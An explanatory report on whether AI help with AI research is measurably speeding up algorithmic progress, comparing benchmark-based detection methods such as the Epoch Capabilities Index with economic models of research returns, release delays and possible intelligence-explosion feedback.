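# Detecting AI-driven acceleration in algorithmic progress and research output

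## What it would mean for AI to speed up AI research

AI research is the search for better ways to build AI systems. It includes designing models, developing training methods, improving training data, and running experiments to test which ideas work. Until recently people did nearly all of it, but by 2026 the companies that build large language models were using them to write much of their research code. If this help is large enough, AI systems should improve faster than before, and outsiders should be able to see the change in things they can measure: the computing power needed to reach a given result, the number of papers, the frequency of model releases, and the test scores of new models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several plausible paths to 2030, in which progress could slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically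 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

People disagree about whether such a change would be visible partly because they use "speed-up" both for a programmer finishing a script sooner and for a whole field moving at twice its old pace. The two can differ by a large factor.

### Compute, efficiency and capability

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts its training data well. The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. If the method stays the same, more training compute produces a more capable model.

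Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains the role of better methods using a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each training method traces a rising line. If a researcher finds a better way to filter the training data, the line shifts left, and each level of capability requires less compute. Epoch AI calls the factor by which the required compute falls the compute efficiency gain. A developer can then reach the same capability with less compute, or use the same compute to reach a higher capability.

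Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a result that used to take 100 units of compute now takes 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. Algorithmic progress is the growth of that efficiency over time, usually given as a factor per year. Published estimates run to severalfold a year, with very wide margins of error. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling training compute and halving the compute requirement quadruples effective compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, so its effective compute is a good deal larger.

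The gain called "algorithmic" also includes the effect of better data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most of it. The size of the gain can also depend on how much compute is used. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, the advantage of the Transformer (the design behind current language models) over an older design grew from a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations to a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. A company that trains larger models on such a design will therefore record rising efficiency even if it invents nothing new that year. Distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also makes efficiency appear to rise, because the accounts usually leave out the compute that went into the large model.

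Capability has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Because models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Neither measure is the same as usefulness in a job. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* describes a trial of six models on the institute's own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

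### From a faster task to a higher score

AI help affects benchmark results through several stages. First, a tool saves somebody time on a task, such as writing the script for an experiment. The time saved turns into research output (more experiments, more ideas tried) to the extent that the rest of the job can keep pace. Some of that output consists of methods that work, and these raise algorithmic efficiency. The developer then uses the methods in a training run, tests the resulting model, and releases it, after which outsiders run their benchmarks. Each stage takes time, so public benchmark data would show any speedup only after a delay.

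| Stage | What one can measure | What else moves the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a task | Controlled trials, staff surveys, logs of coding tools | Easy tasks that nobody would have done without AI |
| Research output | Code merged, papers, dated discoveries | Hiring, wordier code |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute or time to reach a fixed result | Larger scale, better data, distillation |
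| Trained model | Scores inside the company | Bigger training runs |
| Public release | Release dates and counts | Commercial timing, safety reviews |
| Benchmark score | Capability index, time horizon | All of the above, and tuning to the test |

Figures from the top of the table tend to be large but uncertain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts that seven staff members generated with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing those estimates with the time people actually spent gave savings of about 1.5x to 13x. This range covers only the tasks that people chose to give to the agent.

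Speed on a task also differs from value. Making a chart in ten minutes instead of a day is a huge gain in speed, but it may be worth little if nobody would have bothered to draw the chart by hand. In METR's (2026) survey on the value of work with AI, respondents gave estimates of 1.3x for March 2025, in retrospect, and 2x for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any subgroup, and METR sees tentative reasons to doubt the size of the estimates. One way around the problem is to hold the task fixed, as in a November 2026 pilot described in METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese edition of its research notes. Participants were randomly assigned to an older or a newer Claude model, and each had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster.

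Measures further down the table track progress more directly but its cause less directly. METR's *Notes* include a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time, which almost directly measures efficiency, though at toy scale. The *Notes* also cover dated discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which belong under research output. Time horizons are at the far end of the table and can't simply be converted into research speed. As METR (2026) points out, doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if an AI system needs half as many human interventions, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take more work.

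Anthropic surveyed its staff in March 2026 and reported a median productivity uplift from AI of about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists four things this number might mean. It could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, or as much as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Or it could reflect the share of the work that AI systems do, which is hard to convert into a speedup.

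Redwood Research then works through the strongest reading. Research needs experimental compute (computing power spent on trying out ideas) as well as people, and speeding up the people does not increase the compute. If research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, staff who work four times as fast with the same compute produce 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times the algorithmic progress. Redwood Research attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are a judgement, and Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, which would change the 2.15 to 1.5 or 2.6. It also thinks a fourfold speedup is very unlikely on this reading.

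Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, starts from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He uses a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas), which raises each input to its share of the work and multiplies the results. If coding was half of the work and nothing else got faster, the uplift per researcher is √8, or about 2.8. Applying Redwood Research's exponents then reduces the speedup in research and development to about 1.77x. These reductions would occur even if the tools worked perfectly, because coding is only one part of research and labour is only one of several inputs. The 8x figure is itself a doubtful measure of useful code, since AI systems may write more lines for the same function, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

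### Level, slope and a worked example

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's or engineer's output on a given piece of work. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress, measured as the ratio of the new slope to the old on a logarithmic scale, where efficiency that triples every year forms a straight line.

A new technique that gives a one-time doubling of efficiency causes a change of level. The line jumps, then continues parallel to its old course, staying about seven and a half months ahead of schedule. In a trend break, the line gets steeper and stays steeper, so the lead keeps growing.

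Now an illustration with made-up inputs. Coding is a third of research work, and AI makes it three times faster. Nine hours of work used to contain three hours of coding and six of everything else. The coding now takes one hour, so the whole takes seven, and research goes faster by a factor of

1 / (2/3 + 1/9) = 9/7 ≈ 1.29.

If algorithmic progress starts at 3x a year and this whole speedup carries over to it, the slope on a log scale rises by a factor of 1.29 and annual growth becomes 3^1.29, or about 4.1x. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress at the old rate into one, for annual growth of 3 × 3 = 9x. A threefold speedup in coding therefore provides less than a third of the increase needed to double the rate. Even if coding took no time, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.5, and annual growth would be about 5.2x.

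The steeper trend also becomes visible slowly. If efficiency grows at 4.1x a year, it takes about 2.2 years to get as far ahead of the old trend as a single doubling would put it immediately.

The example is pessimistic in assuming that researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions, so that faster coding helps only by freeing up hours. In practice, they will also run analyses that they would once have skipped. The Cobb-Douglas model allows for this, and with the same inputs it gives an uplift of 3^(1/3), about 1.44, and growth of about 4.9x a year. Kwa argues against strictly fixed proportions. If coding was half the work and code could not increase without a matching increase in everything else, no coding tool could have more than doubled the amount of code, but Anthropic reports eight times as much.

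In another respect it is too generous, because it treats a one-time gain in speed as a permanent increase in the growth rate. In the models that Epoch AI describes, efficiency depends on cumulative research effort (people, AI labour and experimental compute added up over the years). A parameter called the returns to research gives the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles, and estimates of it fall on both sides of 1. If it is exactly 1, and research effort rises once by a factor of 1.29 and then grows as before, efficiency grows about 3.6x in the first year instead of 4.1x. Growth then slows back towards 3x a year, leaving a lead of less than three months. On these assumptions, a single improvement in coding tools permanently raises the level of efficiency but only briefly raises its growth rate. A lasting break in the trend requires AI help that keeps growing,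 which is plausible, since the tools improve with every generation of models.

Forethought, a research organisation, makes a related distinction in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), about a later stage when AI systems do all the work. It distinguishes an initial speed-up from "acceleration", in which each increment of capability arrives faster than the last. Acceleration in this sense happens when the returns to research are above 1, and Forethought puts the chance of this for software alone at roughly 50%. This is a stronger condition than a rise in slope, so a forecaster can doubt it and still expect the slope to rise.

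### How large an acceleration

Even people who define acceleration as a rise in slope differ on how large the rise must be. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) counts any lasting increase in the slope of a capability trend. It fitted several curves to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The arrival of this new kind of model does not by itself mean that AI systems had started to speed up research.

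Anthropic sets a higher bar. One of its criteria for dangerous automation of research is a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress that is attributable to AI. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports that it does not observe this. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses a multiplier, the speed of algorithmic progress with AI systems relative to the speed humans would manage alone. No public data series contains the humans-only speed. The essay *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* discusses several years of progress occurring within a single year. Effective compute has grown by roughly 10x a year, so three years of progress in one year would be growth of roughly 1,000x.

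METR chose a threefold acceleration, at which a year's progress would take four months, for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute and published in August 2025. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, forecast whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because models so far apart are hard to compare on any benchmark, METR defined "the same performance" by how an imagined panel of experts would judge the models' economic value.

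This threshold is demanding. With Redwood Research's constants, tripling overall progress would require staff to work about twelve times as fast, if experimental compute and the growth of training runs stayed as they were. The definition also doesn't specify a cause, so a sudden large increase in the supply of chips could satisfy it. The participants thought that unlikely and expected any such acceleration to come mainly from post-training, the methods developers apply after a model's initial training.

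The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed either group's forecasts little, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The experts would have gone above 50% if a panel of experts agreed that AI can replace human researchers, but some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

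Only eighteen people took part, and METR calls some of the aggregates fragile because answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have interpreted the threshold differently than METR intended. The forecasts predate every 2026 model, so the percentages themselves deserve little weight today.

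## The view that public data would show a speedup within months

On this view, outsiders don't need access to an AI company to notice that its research has sped up. They can test its new models without knowing how it divides work between people and machines, so they only need a good scale and enough test results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for this view. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They put models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and found that they could detect it after two to three months. Epoch AI now uses the same approach for its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

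### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark separates models only in the middle of its range. GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 is better than o1, but both would come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, a test of everyday common sense. A web summary of Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that detecting a change in slope requires a stretch of data on either side of it, and that models pass through the middle of any one benchmark too quickly to provide enough.

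Seeing models master several benchmarks in quick succession doesn't help much either, because nobody knows in advance how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another, or how much a given gain in capability raises each score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Someone who switched from following WeirdML to following ARC-AGI would see scores rise more than twice as fast, even though progress had not sped up.

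### From scores to a single scale

Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. Both use the same units, and only the gap between them matters. σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how sharply the score responds to the gap, and it reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. On the ECI scale, WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, which is why the figure is 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

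The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. In a made-up case where both slopes are 1, model B scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one. By the formula, B's capability is 1.39 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.39 below the hard test's, so the two difficulties differ by 2.77 units. If model A scores 50% on the easy test and model C scores 50% on the hard one, C is 2.77 units more capable than A. In practice the slopes are also unknown, and determining them takes many overlapping results.

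The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues exclude any model with three or fewer benchmark results, then find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Because the formula depends only on differences, shifting the whole scale or stretching it evenly would not change any predicted score. They therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

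The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so an assumption about growth can't produce a straight line or a bend in capability over time. Among models that were the best at their release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale a hundred times, the median slope was 0.54. The scores also account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

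Gaming of benchmarks turned out to be a fairly small problem. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report in their own publications than on those they don't, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

The most debatable assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A LessWrong post, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, scores each model on four abilities instead, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which makes it hard to place people and models on one scale. Uneven abilities matter less for detecting a broad speedup than for ranking models, as long as the mix of skills stays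 roughly the same from year to year.

Any finding of acceleration also depends on the assumption that the scale is evenly spaced. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a change in slope means faster or slower progress even though the numbers themselves are arbitrary. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection has some merit. If the upper half of the scale were stretched to twice its length and the slopes of the hard benchmarks were halved to match, most predicted scores would barely change, but recent progress would look twice as fast. Only benchmarks that distinguish between models in both halves of the scale, as WeirdML might with its wide range, would reveal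 the poor fit. The data do not settle the shape of the curve either, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well when Ho and colleagues used it in place of the S-curve.

### A simulated doubling

To find out how soon such a scale would reveal a speedup, Ho and colleagues generated artificial series in which they knew the true date of the change.

1. They spread model releases at random over a period such as 2020 to 2030, with 600 models in their example. Capability rises in a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and from then on two, four or eight times as fast. Each model departs from the line by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units in the example.
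2. They add 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the original rate throughout, again with some noise. People who write tests don't speed up when the models do.
3. The formula turns capabilities and difficulties into scores. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores outside a band such as 5% to 95% drop out.
4. Working only from the scores, they estimate the capabilities afresh and fit a line with one bend, mainly to the frontier models. The fit chooses the date of the bend.
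5. They divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, they count an acceleration as detected.

With noise at its baseline level and every model accelerating, the procedure detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline lengthened detection time by a factor of 4.1 on average, so a change that takes two months to detect in the quietest series would take about eight in the noisiest. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

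The size of the speedup hardly affected how soon it was detected, which surprised Ho and colleagues. The procedure detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. This may be partly because the procedure raises alarms easily. If random scatter alone often pushes the ratio over the threshold, some of the quick detections would have happened without any acceleration, and a larger acceleration couldn't make them happen much sooner.

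### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues checked for false alarms by running the procedure on series with a constant rate of progress. It detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Statisticians commonly aim for a false alarm rate of 5%. A footnote refers readers to an appendix for details, but the appendix has none, so readers can't tell which settings produced the lowest and highest rates.

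Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled, and then the alarm sounds. Even if the procedure never misses a real doubling, the chance rises only to about 23%. With the best false alarm rate, 14%, it would rise to 44%, and with the worst, to 17%. The absence of an alarm could be more informative. If a method nearly always catches a doubling within three months, then three months without an alarm is good evidence that no doubling took place. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the method misses a doubling, and the paper gives detection times but no miss rate.

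Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve investigation, alongside other evidence, and they call the detector ad hoc. Better statistical methods for time series might well reduce the false alarms. Epoch AI's web summary goes further, describing the method as a possible early warning signal and giving the figure of two to three months without the false alarm rate.

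### How realistic the simulation is

Several of the settings match real data closely. Six hundred models in ten years is 60 a year, which is also the number of 2025 releases in the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data. A quarter of 30 benchmarks is seven or eight per model, and the real models in the paper average 7.4. The noise of 0.05 units corresponds to about 1.2 ECI points. The thirteen reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 scatter around their trend line by almost exactly that much.

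The simulated population is much more uniform than the real one, though. With that little noise, nearly all of the 60 simulated models a year lie within 2.4 points of the trend. Of the 60 real models from 2025, only about a dozen lie that close to the frontier trend, and the others include small, cheap and open models well below it. Seven of the real models set a record, and a rough calculation suggests the simulation would produce about twice as many, so the detector would have more records to use than real data would provide.

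A more serious gap is that the appendix describes noise in capability and difficulty but not the kind of noise found in real scores. In the real data, the formula's predictions for held-out scores miss by about ten percentage points because models specialise and testers use different set-ups. The appendix's printed formula even omits the noise in capability after the speedup begins. This is probably a slip, but if the code does the same, detection was easier than it should have been. The paper also mentions runs with 40 to 120 models and 2 to 10 new benchmarks a year, but doesn't report the results.

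Early detection depends on the newest models, whose scores are uncertain. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If the pace of progress had doubled on the day of its release, the frontier would have stood about 3.6 points above the old trend three months later, only slightly more than half the width of that interval. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% range for the next record-setting model's score if the trend continues. A model exactly on the doubled trend would have remained inside that range until about mid-November, five months after the change. Several models together would provide stronger evidence than one, so detection could take less than five months, but two to three months seems optimistic.

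How soon public data would show an acceleration depends most on whether it starts suddenly. A sudden doubling from 14 to 28 points a year puts the frontier 3.5 points ahead of the old trend after three months. If the rate climbs steadily to 28 over two years, the frontier is 0.2 points ahead after three months and takes a year to get 3.5 points ahead. AI help that improves with each generation of models looks more like the gradual case. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous and that detecting them may need specially designed methods. The simulation also measures time from when released models begin to improve faster, which leaves out the delay between research and release.

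### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues then applied the procedure to real scores from 2023 onwards. The fitted line bends in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2, so the procedure did not detect an acceleration. Such a small shortfall means little, and a threshold of exactly 2 is a poor choice for finding doublings because estimates of a true doubling will fall below it about half the time.

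The size of the estimated increase depends on where the series begins and how one divides the models. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse results from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7, with the bend in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which includes models up to December 2025, again dates the bend to April 2024 and puts the increase at 90%. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives this as a rise from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The September 2026 analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models instead of estimating a bend, and gets 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, a ratio of 2.3. All of these analyses find faster progress from some point in 2024.

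METR's time horizons also suggest a speedup. Ho and colleagues cite a possible shortening of their doubling time from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. This agreement is encouraging, but the two measures are not fully independent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a common measurement artefact could explain both results, since people choose and build benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. Epoch AI found its evidence of acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results, so faster growth in the index need not mean that models improved faster at everything.

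The paper appeared in December 2025, twenty months after the break it dates, so it doesn't show that the break could have been detected within months. By July 2024, three record-setting models had been released since the break: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the September 2026 data, their scores rise from 127.6 to 130.0 in ten weeks, whereas the frontier had gained only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A detector might well have signalled a speedup that summer, but the signal would have rested on about five models, most with intervals several points wide, and nobody could have distinguished it from a false alarm. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would still have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

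Scores available in real time are also provisional, because each new result leads to a refit of the whole scale. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by two points in the data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but trails it by a quarter of a point in the September 2026 data. That revision equals about two months of progress at the current rate.

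## The view that public trends would show it late or not at all

Ho and colleagues detected a simulated doubling within two to three months, counting from when released models began to improve faster. Sceptics of public data count from an earlier point, when AI systems begin to help with the research, and they give three independent reasons why benchmarks might show the effect late or not at all. The help takes a long time to reach a released model. It may only make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It may also speed up coding while something else, such as the computing power for experiments, holds research back.

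### The delay between research and score

Adoption takes time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, where AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. That rise took sixteen months, and code was probably the easiest part of the work to hand over. The share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision was still about 1% in early 2026 and reached 26% in August.

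Researchers then test an idea on small models, and on larger ones, before committing a full training run to it. That run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Typical lengths for the other steps, including small-scale tests, safety checks and outside scoring, don't seem to be public.

Just as little is known about how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It reports that companies often use new models in their own research before release. It gives no figure for how long they do so, but lists this among the indicators that would be easiest to start collecting.

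Suppose testing an idea takes two months, training takes three, and checks and scoring take another two. An idea from January would then affect public scores in August. All of these durations except the training time are guesses.

Delay also slows the feedback, since a better model can help build its successor only once it exists. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with R, the ratio of the research productivity that a small gain in capability adds to the productivity that researchers lose because further progress has become harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. However much effort a company puts in, the extra progress cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ a year, where τ is the delay before a gain feeds back into research. Burtsev assumes a τ of half a year, which he considers plausible but did not measure.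 At R = 1.1, the extra progress would then take at least 3.6 years to double. He concludes that the slope of a benchmark trend can't by itself reveal self-amplifying feedback, because a weak loop looks like ordinary acceleration at first, and money and compute can produce fast progress without any such loop.

A fixed delay between internal progress and public release makes an acceleration appear later in the public trend but doesn't change its size. If the pace inside a company doubles in January and the delay is seven months, the public pace doubles in August. A delay can hide an acceleration only while the delay is growing. If it grows from four months to ten over a year, that year's public releases cover only six months of internal progress, so a doubled internal pace looks unchanged in the public trend.

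Toner and colleagues point out that a company whose advantage rests on automated research may keep its best model to itself for longer, and they expect the gap between internal and public models to widen if research accelerates. But to hide a doubling in the pace of progress for three years, the delay before release would have to grow by eighteen months, and the company would have to forgo revenue from its best models throughout. It seems more likely that the delay would grow for a year and then level off, after which the public trend would show the faster pace.

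The delay could also shrink. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of training runs that last two months. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. They can also improve an existing model through post-training, which takes much less time than training a new one. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster in public data. If the delay falls from ten months to four within a year, that year's releases cover eighteen months of research, and steady progress looks one and a half times as fast as it is.

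### AI help that only maintains the old pace

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the offset argument briefly. More automation of AI research does not guarantee faster results, because it may simply be what researchers need in order to keep up the current pace. (Language models drafted most of this report for RAND, a research organisation, and human researchers directed and checked the work.)

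Economists have a standard model of this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones and apply it to AI. With constant exponents, and with E for research effort, it reads

Ȧ = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is its rate of increase. Cunningham and colleagues first count only human labour as the input, then combine it with AI labour and experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much improvement extra input brings. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the improvement. At lower values the gain is smaller, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that a given input can produce.

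Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate,

g = E^λ / A^β.

A straight trend on a log scale requires a constant g, so the numerator and denominator of this fraction have to grow equally fast. The numerator grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the denominator at β times the growth rate of efficiency. In the steady state, efficiency therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. λ/β is the returns to research, the parameter from Epoch AI's models. If β is positive and effort stops growing, progress slows, even though the same number of people are working on it.

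Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady progress has needed ever more research effort. They also cite an estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, a pace that is hard to keep up for long.

The following table shows how much efficiency grows in each of the next three years in an invented field with λ = β = 1, where effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year.

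| What happens to research effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps tripling every year | 3.0x | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| Staff and compute slow to doubling, with no AI help | 2.6x | 2.2x | 2.1x |
| Staff and compute slow to doubling, and AI labour multiplies effort by a further 1.5 each year | 3.0x | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| It doubles at once, then triples every year as before | 5.0x | 3.4x | 3.1x |
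| It starts to grow 4.5x a year | 3.6x | 4.2x | 4.4x |

When AI labour makes up for slower hiring, the efficiency trend is exactly the same as if nothing had changed. Yet after three years AI is multiplying research effort by about 3.4, and efficiency has risen 27-fold, compared with 12-fold without AI. There is no acceleration if that means a rise in slope, but there is a large speedup relative to what people would have managed alone, which is the comparison AI 2027 makes with its multiplier. The efficiency series alone can't show how fast the field would have progressed without AI.

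The weak point of this argument is that the trend stays straight only if AI labour happens to grow at about the rate at which hiring and chip purchases slow down. An approximate match could last a year or two, but there is no obvious reason for it to last longer, especially if each generation of models is much more useful than the last. The offset is therefore a better reason to expect a smaller bend in the trend than to expect no bend.

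### How a one-time gain fades

The table's fourth case is a single large improvement, such as a coding tool that doubles research effort and then improves no further. Efficiency grows fivefold in the first year, but by the third year its growth is almost back to normal. The field stays about seven and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The production function also determines how fast growth returns to its steady-state rate, g*. The growth rate g changes at the rate β · g · (g* − g), so when g is close to g*, the excess shrinks at a rate of about β · g* a year. For β = 1 and growth of 3x a year, g* is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the excess halves in ln 2 / 1.10 ≈ 0.63 years, again about seven and a half months. This is a linear approximation, not a published estimate, and it understates the speed of the return after a change as large as a doubling of effort. In that case,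 the full equation leaves only a third of the excess after seven and a half months and a fifth after a year.

A smaller β makes the gain last longer. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If λ is 1, β would be between about 0.53 and 0.83, and the same approximation gives a half-life of nine to fourteen months. Seven models set a record on the ECI in 2025. At that rate, an excess with a half-life of seven and a half months would halve over about four records. Few analysts would be confident in a slope based on four points, and they might easily mistake the episode for a single good model.

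The equation also implies a delay when the break is lasting. In the table's last case, research effort switches permanently to growing 4.5x a year, but efficiency grows only 3.6x in the first year. Efficiency growth starts to rise immediately but takes a couple of years to get close to its new rate.

### When feedback outruns the offset

So far E has grown at a rate set from outside. But if better AI systems supply the research effort, progress itself makes E grow, and the offset may fail. Eth and Davidson explain this with a toy model in which AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers.

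- If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months for it. The one after that takes eighteen papers, and four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down.
- If the next doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. On paper, progress becomes infinite after eight months.

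The dividing line is returns to research of exactly 1, where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last. With returns at the estimated 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottleneck, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and no plausible slowdown in hiring would offset this.

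Even a feedback loop that eventually fizzles out could be easy to notice. In one example, Eth and Davidson assume returns of 0.7 and a software doubling time of one month when AI systems first take over all the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

These replies are convincing about full automation, but they have little bearing on the present, when people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers partial automation. They multiply the returns to research by the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and by the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute. Their rough calibration puts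 it below 1 for now.

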